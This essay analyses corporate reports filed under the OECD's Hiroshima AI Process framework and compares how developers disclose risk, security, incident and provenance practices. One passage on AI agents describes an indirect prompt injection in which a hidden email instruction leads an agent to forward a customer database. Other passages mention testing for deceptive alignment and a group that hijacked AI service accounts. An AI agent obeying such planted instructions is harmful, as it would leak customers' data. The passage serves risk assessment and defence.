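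Meta and Mistral have both released models whose weights anyone can download, so their reports would have been especially useful for showing how developers deal with misuse of such models. A developer cannot recall these models or watch how people use them, so it has to deal with misuse quite differently from a company that runs its model on its own servers.

No Chinese developer has filed either, and a company based in China was almost certainly ineligible under version 1. China is not a member of the OECD or GPAI, and it is not known to have adhered to the Recommendation. The OECD's *Complete the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework by 15 April 2025* put the condition more loosely, inviting developers from all jurisdictions that "adhere to the OECD AI Principles". China's 2019 endorsement of the G20's AI principles, which draw on the OECD's, is not the same as adhering to the Recommendation.

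The OECD evidently accepts reports from parts of a larger group, since TELUS and TELUS Digital filed separately in 2025 and West Lake filed as a division of Palo Alto Research. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan, for example, might therefore have been able to report on its own work. It is much less clear that it could have reported on models its parent had trained in China, because the rules do not define "based in" for a group that works in several countries.

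## What the organizations reported

Five months after most of the first reports appeared, the OECD published an analysis of 20 of them. Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito wrote it and examined the answers by theme, from risk management to social benefits. The OECD calls the results "preliminary insights".

Seven of the 20 organizations that reported are Japanese and six are American. The 20 include Google and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school and a consulting firm. The OECD names no companies and gives no counts in its list of ten main findings. It writes that "many" or "most" organizations do something, so "many" could mean eight of the 20 or fifteen.

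The findings also cover only what the organizations wrote about themselves, which the OECD does not verify before publication. In its press release, the OECD (2025) cited the analysis as showing that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The reports show only that developers say they are taking such steps.

The ten findings do not rank the reports. Filers strongly objected to ranking because they thought it would penalize honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their concern is reasonable. KDDI, a Japanese telephone company, wrote that it has no incentive program for people who disclose risks, and a ranking might have placed it below a company that avoided the question. But without grading, someone who reads only the OECD's findings cannot tell which companies answered in detail and which wrote a single sentence.

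### Risk classification and EU law

The OECD found that filers generally classify risks with the help of existing frameworks, such as its own AI principles and the European Union's AI Act. The Act, a 2024 law, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and bans a few of them. Filers also combine numerical measures with expert judgment. Some, especially the larger technology firms, consider effects on society as a whole, while others assess one application at a time.

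Some companies based far from Europe refer to EU law in their reports. KDDI classifies risks separately for each use of AI and says it takes into account Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the EU's AI Act, and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that provides IT and customer services, keeps an inventory of its AI tools and assesses them against the Act's risk categories. Both companies were already using ideas from the Act when they filed in the spring of 2025, before most of its duties applied.

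Hersey's *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (2025) found that the OECD's analysis emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how filers govern AI. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because keeping separate practices for Europe is harder. The reports give only a hint of this effect. KDDI lists the EU AI Act among its references but does not explain which of its practices, if any, come from it, and a company can list a law without changing its practices. Other filers use guidance from outside the EU. Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that builds language models and chips, classifies risks using two Japanese guides, and Google cites the NIST framework in its answer on classification.

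### Testing at a model developer and at two telephone companies

Many organizations told the OECD that they use red teaming or AI tools to test their systems. The clearest difference among the organizations is that only the developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds.

Google explains its thresholds in some detail. One set concerns misuse of a model by people. The other concerns deceptive alignment, which broadly means that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The procedure works roughly like this:

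1. Google runs "early warning evaluations" on its most advanced models. It gives the model extra tools during these tests, so that the results also reflect what people may soon build with it.
2. An alert level flags a model that might reach a threshold before the next round of tests.
3. If models improve so fast that this safety margin looks too small, Google may test more often or adjust the alert level.
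4. For misuse, the planned responses include security measures against theft of the model's weights, further safety training, and filters that detect and block misuse. For deceptive alignment, Google may monitor the model automatically.

Google describes AI-specific tests and names some of the dangers it tests for, including hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation (models that spread copies of themselves). Its answers on risk do not give the thresholds or any test results. Its answers in part 1 do not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although the Code does. Google's separate Frontier Safety Framework covers these weapons, so the omission is probably due to the questionnaire, which has no question about them.

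Google's most specific answer on testing describes external tests of Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024. External groups, including a government body, designed their own tests of a particular subject area. Some worked on this full-time and others for one or two days a week. Some probed the model by hand, while others built automatic tests and reported numbers. Google does not name the groups or the subject, or say whether anyone did the same for Gemini 2.0, a newer model it mentions elsewhere in the report.

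KDDI answered the same questions by describing a process that would suit almost any new project. When a team plans an AI system, it works through a checklist of risks. Internal auditors then interview the team about its answers, and if necessary KDDI consults an advisory board of outside experts on the use of data. The checklist comes with examples of suitable test methods, but KDDI does not name them in the report.

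TELUS, a Canadian telephone company, has folded AI into its existing management of data risks. A team that wants to use AI fills in a Data Enablement Plan, a single form that covers privacy, security and responsible AI. Trained "data stewards" in each business unit help with this, and the level of risk determines how senior a manager has to be to accept it. If the plan calls for it, TELUS also runs what it calls purple teaming:

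1. The team defines how the system should behave and how it could cause harm.
2. It writes test scenarios for those risks.
3. It runs the tests and measures the results.
4. It refines the tests to find where the system needs more protection.
5. It reports the problems to the developers and tests again after they have made changes.

Unlike ordinary red teaming, purple teaming brings together the people who attack the system, the people who have to fix it, and staff with little technical knowledge. TELUS describes this sensible method well, but the company writes only that it "may" use purple teaming where appropriate, so the reader does not know how many systems it has tested this way.

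Managing AI through existing procedures is reasonable for a company that mostly uses other people's models, because it already has auditors and privacy staff, and managers know how to work with them. However, such procedures mainly check whether somebody has thought about a risk. An auditor who interviews a project team will find out whether it considered false answers, but the team may not know how often its chatbot gives them unless it has run a test. KDDI also controls ELYZA, which develops language models. KDDI's report describes how ELYZA filters training data, but not how it tests the finished models.

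Two other reports are odder, one of them from TELUS Digital. When asked how it tests systems before they leave development, the company listed ten kinds of software testing, from functional tests to unit tests, none of them specific to AI. Its report also includes one of the rare numerical scales, on which a risk score of 2.5 or below is low and 3.5 or above is high. But the scale rates requests to change software and has no particular connection with AI. In places, the company seems unsure of its own practices, writing that it "appears to have" a comprehensive approach to risk and that its assessments "likely" consider systemic risks. These passages read as if someone had summarized TELUS Digital's policy documents without knowing how the company works.

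Preferred Networks appears to give inconsistent answers about red teaming. It writes under question 1c that it is still "considering" red teaming for its language models, under 1f that an outside organization will do it, and under 2e and 2h that the company already does it as necessary. The answers to 2e and 2h could refer to other products. The company's report is 13 pages long and Google's is 28, according to the *HAIP Report Annex* (2026), a list of the reports by the think tank Brookings.

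### Security of models and data

The OECD found that the reporting organizations use several layers of protection. They test systems in secure environments and release them in stages. They also filter the training data, adjust the model with further training, and check its outputs. To protect their computers, many use penetration testing, in which authorized testers try to break in, and zero-trust architecture, which checks every request, even from inside the network. To protect privacy, they commonly encrypt data and collect less personal information.

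Google describes its staged releases fairly clearly. It tests a product internally, then gives it to trusted outside testers, and finally opens it to a small share of users. It also adds countries and languages in stages, and requires additional tests before people under 18 can use a product. On training data, Google filters out material that breaks its strictest policies and labels some of the rest, for example by how toxic the text is. The labels are meant to make later safety training easier.

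The answers to 2g, the long question about security, show how differently organizations can treat the same form. The next table covers three of the question's topics.

| Filer | Protection of model weights | Frequency of security reviews | Insider threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, under central security teams | "Routine" evaluations and audits, no interval given | Has a dedicated team |
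| KDDI | Protects information according to its importance, under a certified security standard; does not mention weights | At least once a year | Detects threats through monitoring; does not mention insiders |
| Preferred Networks | Chooses measures for each product after security testing; does not mention weights | Policies yearly, as scheduled | Monitors system logs and changes to access rights |
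| TELUS | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

TELUS answered all of question 2g with one paragraph on building security into projects from the start. If it has no valuable weights, the part about weights hardly matters, but it could have said so. The part about insider threats matters to any telephone company. KDDI said it reviews its security "at least once a year", which is more useful to a reader than Google's "routine", even though Google very likely reviews its security more often.

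The reports were equally uneven on copyright. KDDI writes that ELYZA signs licensing agreements and leaves out websites whose robots.txt file, a standard set of instructions for web crawlers, forbids collection. Google also emphasizes robots.txt, along with a similar control of its own that thousands of publishers use to keep their sites out of AI training. Both approaches leave it to website owners to opt out. TELUS writes about teaching its employees to use generative AI appropriately, which has little to do with whose work is used to train a model.

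A few filers mention security problems that might come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Google, for example, refers to a paper in which its researchers discuss four sources of danger from AGI: misuse, misalignment, accidents, and structural risks.

### What filers disclose, and to whom

Companies that serve consumers tend to publish system cards and general reports about their AI work, according to the OECD. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclose information through contracts.

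Preferred Networks, for example, takes the second approach. It gives customers technical documents when it delivers a system and discloses test results only if a contract requires it. KDDI shares the terms of use for its advanced AI systems with users but does not publish those terms.

One practical reason for this is that business customers can tailor AI systems and use them in many different settings, as Salesforce points out in its report. The developer's test results may be a poor guide to how the customer's version behaves, and a contract lets the two sides agree on what the customer needs to know. But only the parties to the contract get that information. If a bank buys a system to help it handle complaints, the bank may see the test results, but the people who complain and any researchers who want to study the system do not. Small customers are also worse off because they have less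 power to insist on a clause about testing.

Even the division between the two groups is not very neat. Preferred Networks is more forthcoming than Google on question 3d, which asks whether the filer provides information about the sources of its training data.

| Filer | Answer to 3d |
|---|---|
| Google | Yes, in its model cards and technical reports |
| KDDI | Only when necessary, and without trade secrets or private data |
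| Preferred Networks | Yes, with links to a blog post, a paper and a download page for one named model, PLaMo 100B |
| TELUS | Yes, in the interface and help pages of its customer support chatbot |

Google's answer only refers readers to other documents, without specifying which card or report to open or what information it contains about the data. TELUS described how it explains its chatbot to customers but did not say where any training data came from. It gave more useful information about the chatbot itself, reporting that an outside body evaluated the tool in 2024 against ISO 31700-1, an international standard for building privacy into products. Readers can follow up on this claim without relying on TELUS.

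The OECD found that reporting organizations often work with academics and governments but less with civil society, such as consumer groups and human rights organizations. The answers to question 7d, which is specifically about such groups, support this finding. KDDI referred to its page on charitable activities and then described a partnership with Amazon Web Services to help businesses and local governments use generative AI. Preferred Networks wrote one sentence, saying that it meets citizen and consumer groups when it sits on government committees.

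Some filers do more. TELUS has invited the public to its purple teaming sessions, for example at an AI conference in September 2024, and Google works on standards with Thorn, an organization that fights child sexual abuse. But none of these answers describes a company changing a product because a group objected to it, which would be better evidence of influence than a list of partners.

### Governance and incidents

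Most of the governance structures in the reports are of a kind common in large companies. The OECD found dedicated teams, specialized committees and board oversight. Preferred Networks has an AI governance team directly under its board, and TELUS has a Data & Trust Office.

It is much harder to learn what these bodies decide. Google comes closest to explaining this. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews early assessments of new model abilities and later test data on the finished model. Google says the council's decisions "inform releases", which could mean that the council can stop a release or that someone else reads its opinion before going ahead. Google gives no example of the council delaying or changing a model.

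On incidents, the OECD reported a greater willingness to share lessons from failures. The reports of Google, KDDI and Preferred Networks give little sign of it:

- Google has published information about incidents on its blog and on a status page for its cloud services. In the report it links to one example without describing it. It also has an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.
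- KDDI shares information with public institutions and industry associations, in the same way for AI as for its other systems. On whether it keeps records of how it dealt with incidents, it wrote only that it has a risk management system for this.
- Preferred Networks stated that it had not experienced any incidents with advanced AI systems. If one occurred, it would tell customers as its contracts require, or use release notes and similar means.

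The agreement within the Frontier Model Forum may well be the most useful of these arrangements, since a developer that finds a new way to misuse models can warn the others quickly. But its warnings go to competitors, not the public. The statement from Preferred Networks is welcome because it is definite, but its value depends on what the company counts as an incident, which the report does not explain. One company might count a chatbot giving a customer a badly wrong answer, while another might not.

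### Content provenance

The OECD's findings are most critical on how organizations disclose AI use and mark AI-generated content. Most filers tell users, in their policies or on the screen, that they are dealing with AI, but far fewer mark the content itself. The OECD found that larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials (signed metadata about how someone made and edited a file). Its press release described such tools as limited "beyond some large firms".

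Google is one of those firms. Its SynthID tool at first watermarked images and audio, and can now also identify text and video made with the Gemini app. Google has released the text version for other developers to use. Google also sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops the standard for content credentials, and was introducing that standard in Search, Ads and YouTube. It describes watermarking as "nascent and case-specific".

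The two Japanese companies were still at the research stage. KDDI was studying image watermarks and how to detect machine-translated text, but had put neither into operation. Preferred Networks was researching provenance and relied on a notice in its interface.

A notice on the screen helps the person using the chatbot, but not someone who later receives a copy of the text or picture without the notice. Watermarks are meant to solve this problem. They are more useful when many developers use them, because if only a few large firms do, anyone who wants unmarked content can use another company's model. The Code does little to change this, since it calls for watermarks only where technically feasible.

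### Safety research and social benefits

In the first reports, filers describe a wide range of research, including work on cybersecurity, bias and fairness, often done with governments, universities and non-profits. The OECD also concludes that research and investment in AI safety are growing, but the reports are a poor basis for that conclusion because version 1 did not ask what organizations spent and there was no earlier round to compare with.

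The research efforts that the organizations reported vary widely in scale. Google counts more than 300 papers on responsible AI. It also helped set up a fund for independent safety researchers, which started with $10 million. This is one of the few sums of money in the answers, and Google does not say how much of it was its own. KDDI's research subsidiary takes part in a Japanese national project to organize research on AI security and has launched a public website with the results. Preferred Networks answered the question on research projects mainly by listing the government committees it sits on, including one that deals with the G7 reporting framework.

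The longest lists of good causes came in answers to the questions on social benefits. The OECD mentions healthcare, education, accessibility and climate action, and notes that organizations link their projects to the UN Sustainable Development Goals. KDDI is investing in AI-guided drones for emergencies and in phone masts that use AI to go into sleep mode. Preferred Networks mentions climate prediction, digital models of the human body, and educational material for elementary school children. It also mentions that its employees can work remotely, although that is not really a benefit of AI.

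Few of these answers include a result. KDDI does not say how much electricity the masts save or whether a drone has helped in a real emergency. Preferred Networks is one exception. It says computers with its low-power chips have ranked first several times in the Green500, a public list of the most energy-efficient supercomputers. Otherwise, the companies use the last part of the form to describe projects they are proud of and say very little about how much good those projects do.

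This part is also hard to read as evidence about the Code, because a telephone company might well develop drones and energy-saving masts for commercial reasons. Action 9 calls on organizations to prioritize AI for global problems, but a list of projects does not show whether a company put them ahead of other work.

### AI agents in the 2026 reports

Filers asked the OECD to update the questionnaire every year to keep up with new risks, including those of AI agents. In version 2.0, the OECD kept the same seven themes and asked directly about agents, which it had not done in version 1. Several questions now combine checkboxes with free text, which the OECD notes lets readers see how many organizations report a practice. The second-round findings therefore include these numbers.

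The OECD counted what the 26 filers that build or deploy agents, out of the first 31 of 2026, reported about the risks:

| What the filer reported | Organizations (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| How its risk management deals with agents throughout a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessments that cover the whole system as well as the model | 8 |

The last row matters most because an agent's risk depends on more than its model. The eight filers also consider the tools the agent can use, the data and memory it can access, the other systems it is connected to, and the kind of work it does. Some map how an attacker could exploit the system, while others review its design or go through the workflow step by step.

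Suppose a company lets an agent answer its email. The developer has thoroughly tested the underlying model, which refuses to write anything harmful. The company then gives the agent access to its customer database and permission to send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the customer list, and the agent follows them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and Google was already testing for it in 2025. Tests of the model's answers to harmful requests might never have revealed the danger, but someone who looked at the agent's permissions could have spotted it in a few minutes.

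Most small companies could assess the whole system without a large safety team. The OECD quotes one with fewer than ten employees that checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

The other 18 organizations may do so too without having described it, but because version 2.0 includes specific questions about agents, the omission is more significant than it would have been in 2025. Six of the 26 build or use agents but reported no specific practice for identifying their risks. Organizations that volunteer for a scheme like this are probably more careful than average, so this result is worse than the OECD's headline figure of 77% suggests.

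The counts also combine organizations that use agents very differently. Some filers have a handful of agents that help with internal research. At the other extreme, the OECD mentions agent features across thousands of product releases, and filers use agents in healthcare, legal research and online marketplaces. Having no specific practice is a minor gap for an organization that runs a few research assistants but a serious one for an organization that has put agents in front of patients, and the OECD's totals don't show which of these describes any of the six without one.

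## How three AI developers answered the same questions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft filed reports of very different lengths in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues count 10 pages in Anthropic's, 30 in OpenAI's and 60 in Microsoft's. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft trains a family of smaller models called Phi and also builds products such as Copilot on OpenAI's technology. All three had already published a lot about AI safety, so the reports probably differ in length mainly because each company put a different amount of that material into the form.

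### Classifying risks

Question 1a is about how the filer defines and classifies risks. Anthropic answered with one sentence referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website about safety practices and public commitments. A reader who stays on the OECD's site learns nothing about how Anthropic classifies risks.

OpenAI explained two levels from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If a model scores "High" for a dangerous capability, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. If the model scores "Critical", OpenAI needs them before it develops the model further. The company also sorts risks into acceptable ones, ones it has to reduce, and unacceptable ones. It lists eight areas it watches, including privacy, bias, and help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological attacks. Readers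 can compare this scheme with the published framework and with OpenAI's system cards. In its answer, OpenAI does not explain what a model would have to do to score "High", or how any of its models had scored.

Microsoft began with general remarks about AI governance, including one paragraph that appears twice in a row, but then gave the clearest answer of the three. It names three capabilities that call for extra scrutiny and defines each in a sentence:

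- significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks;
- the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.

Microsoft may deploy a model with low or medium risk in these areas if it has appropriate safeguards. A model with high or critical risk needs further review and mitigation first. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause development and deployment. Outsiders could hold the company to that promise only if they learned of such a risk. In its answer, Microsoft does not give the risk level of any of its models or say whether it has ever paused one.

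Unlike Google, OpenAI and Microsoft both brought up chemical and biological dangers here, although the form does not ask about them.

### Security and insider threats

On 2g, the long question about security, Anthropic again wrote one sentence. It names two sections of the Transparency Hub, one of them titled "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". The other two companies answered at length:

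| Topic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight or method | A committee of the board oversees security | Product teams model possible attacks, with specific guidance for AI |
| Model weights | Only staff whose roles require it have access | Encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and grants access only when staff need it |
| Frequency of reviews | "Continuously", with an outside audit at least once a year | Standards at least yearly; systems typically at the design stage, before major updates and at least yearly |
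| Insider threats | Has a dedicated team | Has a dedicated team, which it names; its red teams assume that the attacker is already inside |

Microsoft copied each of the five sub-questions and answered underneath, so a reader can easily see that none is missing. Any filer could easily do the same. The company also gives large numbers, such as more than 10,000 people in its threat intelligence community and over 300 hostile groups tracked in 2023. These mostly reflect Microsoft's size and have little bearing on how hard it would be to steal a particular model.

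OpenAI lists six measures for securing AI infrastructure, including trusted computing for AI chips, and links to a blog post about them, but it does not say which it has put in place. It also describes its practices as "aligned with" several security standards, which is a weaker claim than being certified. The yearly outside audit is the best thing to check, because the auditor has to put findings in writing and a large customer can ask to see them.

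Neither company says how many people can access the weights of its best model, what the auditors found, or whether anyone has ever broken in. Some of this may have to stay private, but publishing the date of the last audit or a rough number of people with access would do little to help a thief.

### Sharing information about incidents

Anthropic gave one of its few fuller answers to question 4f, on sharing information about incidents and reporting them publicly. It referred again to its Transparency Hub and, like Google, mentioned the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Readers can check this because the forum announced the agreement publicly. The agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, which overlap with incidents but are not the same. Anthropic did not answer the part about public reporting.

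OpenAI answered yes to 4f and listed the ways it shares information "when appropriate": direct contact with customers and researchers, legally required disclosures, public posts about incidents "with broader impact", and voluntary initiatives. It names no incident and does not explain what counts as broader impact. The answer also leaves out more useful material that OpenAI links to under 4g, a question about sharing research and best practices: five of its own publications about how it disrupted covert influence operations and other misuse of its models.

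Microsoft described an actual case in which a group collected customers' login details that were exposed on public websites and used them to get into accounts with AI services. The group then altered what the services could do and resold the access, along with instructions for producing harmful content. A federal court in Virginia unsealed Microsoft's complaint in January 2025, and in February the company named four of the developers behind the group's tools. A court order also let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. This is the easiest statement to check in any of the nine answers, because the court keeps its own record of the case.

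Microsoft was also the victim in this case, and it fought back successfully. The answer includes no example of Microsoft publicly reporting a failure of its own model. Microsoft comes closer to the subject under 4d, where it says that none of its "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from AI malfunctions or ordinary use, and that all of them involved people trying to misuse its products. This is reassuring if true, but Microsoft does not say how many such events there were and, like Preferred Networks, does not explain what it counts as an incident.

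### Counting the pointer answers

A pointer answer only sends the reader to another document or to another answer. One way to count them consistently is to strike out the references and see whether anything more than a bare "yes" remains. This gives the following totals for April 2025:

| Filer | Pages | Pointer answers (of 39) | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 33 | Its own website |
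| OpenAI | 30 | 4 | Other answers in the same report |
| Microsoft | 60 | 0 | |

The six exceptions in Anthropic's report are 1d, which has only a yes/no box, and 3a, 4a, 4b, 4f and 5a. Of the 33 pointers, only 7c, on projects that support the UN Sustainable Development Goals, is debatable. There, Anthropic adds that the linked section describes Constitutional AI, its method of training models on a set of written principles. This doesn't answer the question, so 7c is counted as a pointer, but a more generous reader would count 32.

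The four OpenAI answers that only give a reference are 1f, 3e, 6b and 6c, although 1f opens with "Yes" before it refers to 1c. Several others, such as 5a and 7a, are not counted because they add something new after the reference. The nearest case in Microsoft's report is 3e, which is mostly a list of links. However, question 3e is about other methods of being transparent, so a list of published documents is a reasonable answer.

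The last column of the table is as important as the totals because it shows where the pointers lead. OpenAI's lead to text that the OECD has published and that OpenAI cannot quietly edit, while Anthropic's lead to its own website, which it can change at any time.

### Other answers that say little

Question 6c asks about joint projects and research on AI safety, but OpenAI responded by referring to 5b, its answer on labelling AI-generated content. This was probably a mistake, because its answer to 6a, which covers research grants and partnerships with universities, would have fitted well. The Secretariat's checks would not catch an answer like this.

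Some answers are general assurances that almost any company could give and nobody could disprove. When asked how testing leads to action (question 2b), OpenAI wrote that the results of red teaming "often lead to downstream mitigation efforts", such as retraining, and that it prioritizes actions by impact and feasibility. The answer may be true, but OpenAI did not name a model, a problem that testers found or a change that followed.

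Microsoft's answer to the same question has a different weakness. Nearly every sentence already appears under 1b, and the reused text describes how Microsoft measures risks, with little about what the company did with the results. Most of 6c likewise repeats 6a. Elsewhere the report refers to a "Section 5D", although part 5 has only two questions, and to a "Measurement section" that does not exist. Someone evidently pasted in text from another document, most likely a draft of Microsoft's yearly Responsible AI Transparency Report, whose next edition was due a month later. Reusing text is sensible, but the page count then partly reflects how much Microsoft had already written for other purposes.

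Finally, a filer can answer only half of a compound question. Question 4a covers both governance and when the filer updates its policies. OpenAI answered the first half well, saying that a group of senior leaders reviews safety tests before major launches, a board committee oversees risk decisions, and a safety board set up with Microsoft also reviews some launches. On the second half, OpenAI wrote only that it "regularly iterates" on its policies.

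### Answers with facts in them

The reports also contain statements that readers can use. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o, one of its main models, before launch. The testers came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and had several months to test versions of the model at different stages of training and safety work. OpenAI also links to the model's system card, so readers can check the figures there and ask for the same ones about the next model.

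These figures measure the effort put into testing, not what the testers found, how many of the problems OpenAI fixed, or whether anything they reported affected the launch. The example was nearly a year old. OpenAI had since published system cards for several newer systems, including GPT-4.5 and o1, but gave no comparable figures for them in the report. For o1, it named two independent testers, Apollo and METR, and said what each tested for.

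Microsoft's most informative passage appears, oddly, under the question about staff training. It describes Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. An internal review of sensitive uses identified the main danger as summaries containing findings that are not in the report. Microsoft then tested for different kinds of discrepancy and required a radiologist to sign off on every draft. More than 100 radiologists tried the tool on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none.

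By the same figures, more than a quarter of the drafts needed heavier editing or were no use. Filers rarely publish figures that let readers work out how often their products fall short. The passage also explains the company's review process far better than the general description around it does. But it appears under 4b, where a hospital seeking information about medical AI is unlikely to look.

In the same answer, Microsoft reports that employees submitted 396 sensitive cases for review in 2024, 77% of them about generative AI. It does not say how many of these projects the reviewers stopped, which would have been more useful to know.

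Anthropic's most definite answer is also under 4b. Anthropic says that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after, and that new employees learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. The two-sentence answer covers the question completely, and Anthropic could have answered many of the other 33 questions the same way.

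### The case for links

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for answering with links, because AI companies have signed many overlapping pledges. The version of its commitments page that best matches the report lists eight of them, including the Code, and explains that Anthropic wanted to cover their common themes in one place (Anthropic, 2024). Microsoft's report opens with almost the same observation about overlap but continues for 60 pages.

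One well-maintained page is easier to keep correct than eight separate documents, as Microsoft's misnumbered references illustrate. It also saves work when others ask similar questions. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic referred it to the "Post-Deployment Monitoring" section of the Transparency Hub. Five of the pointers in the OECD report lead to the same section.

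Updates can also make the links in an old report more useful. The earliest version of that section had nothing about employees who want to raise concerns. By 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) had added three channels for them, one of them anonymous, so the links in the April report led to more information in September than on the first day.

Linked documents can also contain more detail than a company would put in a questionnaire, such as the test results in system cards, but they don't always. Anthropic's answer on training data (3d) refers to a "Model Report" on its website. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which assessed the company's public documents on Claude 4, a later model, found that the privacy documentation did not identify specific data sources.

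### Where the links lead

The argument for links depends on whether the linked pages contain the answers, and for question 1a the linked section did. It described two capability thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for autonomous AI research. Anthropic explained that a model past a threshold would pose "intolerable levels of risk" under its existing safeguards. That is close to the definition of unreasonable risk that the OECD was asking for, and Anthropic could have given it in the form in two sentences.

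The results for 2g were much poorer. The section titled "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" described no program against insiders. It listed regular reviews of possible threats, outside assessments, checks on suppliers and security features for business customers, but did not mention model weights or how often the reviews took place. The most relevant fact was in a different section, which 2g does not refer to, where Anthropic wrote that it protects its models with two-party controls. Such controls generally prevent one person acting alone from getting access.

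The section linked from Anthropic's answer to 4f covered the Frontier Model Forum, work with government testers, and collaboration with academics and other experts, but did not mention incidents. A government official who wanted to know which developers publicly report incidents could therefore read both the answer and the section without learning whether Anthropic does. The same official could find out within a minute or two that OpenAI and Microsoft have insider threat teams.

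In the PDF of its report, Anthropic (2025) linked most of the pointers to a single long web page, not to the section each one names, so readers have to find the section themselves. Two answers refer to the "Model Report" but link to that same page, which has no section of that name.

The bigger problem is that the page has changed. In the version of 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) had renamed several sections, so that 10 of the 33 pointers now contain at least one outdated title. Most are still easy to match. The change in content matters more:

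| Subject | Version that matches the April 2025 report | Version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy (1a) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |
| Insider threats (2g) | In the section title only | Not mentioned |
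| Training on users' data (2f) | No training on users' prompts or outputs by default | Customers can opt out of training in their settings |

The last row is the most serious case. A hospital that followed the link under 2f in April 2025 would have read that Anthropic did not train its models on what users typed unless they opted in. Someone who follows the same link today finds that customers have to opt out. Nothing in the OECD report indicates that the default has changed, so they could easily assume that this was always Anthropic's position.

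Several answers refer to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has also changed. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.1 took effect two weeks before the report, and six newer versions had followed by July 2026. Still, a dated changelog is a much better answer to the question of when a company updates its policies than OpenAI's "regularly".

Anthropic offers archived copies of its commitments page for each half-year since January 2025, a good practice that makes comparisons like the one above possible. But the links in the OECD report open the current page, so readers have to know that the archive exists and work out which copy they need. Half-yearly copies can also miss changes made in between. The date on the page is unreliable too, because the earliest version gives November 2024 as its last update but describes Anthropic's Economic Index,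 which the company launched in February 2025.

Written answers let readers notice when a company changes its wording. Under 3a, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a system card or an addendum "with each model release". By August 2025 its website promised one with each new model *family*, which could mean fewer of them. The practice may not have changed, since another passage on the earlier page already mentioned model families. But the old wording is still on the OECD's site, so a reader can compare the two and ask about the difference.

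Links are useful for supplementing a written answer but work badly as a replacement for one. OpenAI's answer about GPT-4o uses them better, giving the main facts in the report and linking to the system card. If Anthropic had written two sentences under each question and kept all its links, its report would still have been the shortest of the three, and most of the objections would not apply.

### The reports of 2026

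It is unclear whether the three companies gave fuller answers on risks, security and incidents in the reports that the OECD published in October 2026. Length is a less reliable guide than it was in 2025, because a single ticked box in version 2.0 of the OECD's framework can be a more definite answer than a page of prose.

The companies' own documents did cover more subjects by then. Microsoft listed three capabilities under 1a in 2025, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds two more, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, the subjects on which its first report was weakest. Anthropic describes this framework as its way of complying with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and with other regulations, so the OECD's questions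 were probably not the main reason for writing it.

Anthropic's new report is for the second quarter of 2026. The company revised its commitments page on 23 July, about ten weeks before the OECD published the report. If Anthropic again answered mainly with links, some of them may have led to different text before the public could read the answers.

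## Why the reports are hard to compare, and what the 2026 questionnaire changed

On 21 January 2026, Bogen and nine colleagues published the broadest outside study of the first reports, written for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit. They concluded that the loose design of version 1 had let very different organizations take part but had also made their answers hard to compare.

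The researchers read the 24 reports that were online by late November 2025. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society groups, and staff at large developers and deployers. They do not say how many interviews they held.

The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, which gave them a convenience sample of people who happened to see the invitation and cared enough to reply, so the results can't represent the AI industry as a whole. This matters less for comparing the reports, because the survey mostly covered awareness of the framework and reasons for taking part, and anyone can read the reports directly.

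Sorting the reports into types still took judgment. The annex by Bogen and colleagues gives each report's length, country and size class but not its type, so an outsider would have to redo the sorting to check it.

Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are among its general donors. It also discloses that co-author Joshua Meltzer had taken a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time its study came out. According to the study, no donation influenced its findings. It criticizes large developers without naming them. The only filers it singles out for unusual answers are TELUS Digital and the consulting firm Data Privacy and AI, neither of which is among the disclosed donors. Leaving out the large developers' names may just be tact, but readers have to guess which developers the harshest passages describe.

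### What the researchers counted

| Feature | Result for the 24 reports |
|---|---|
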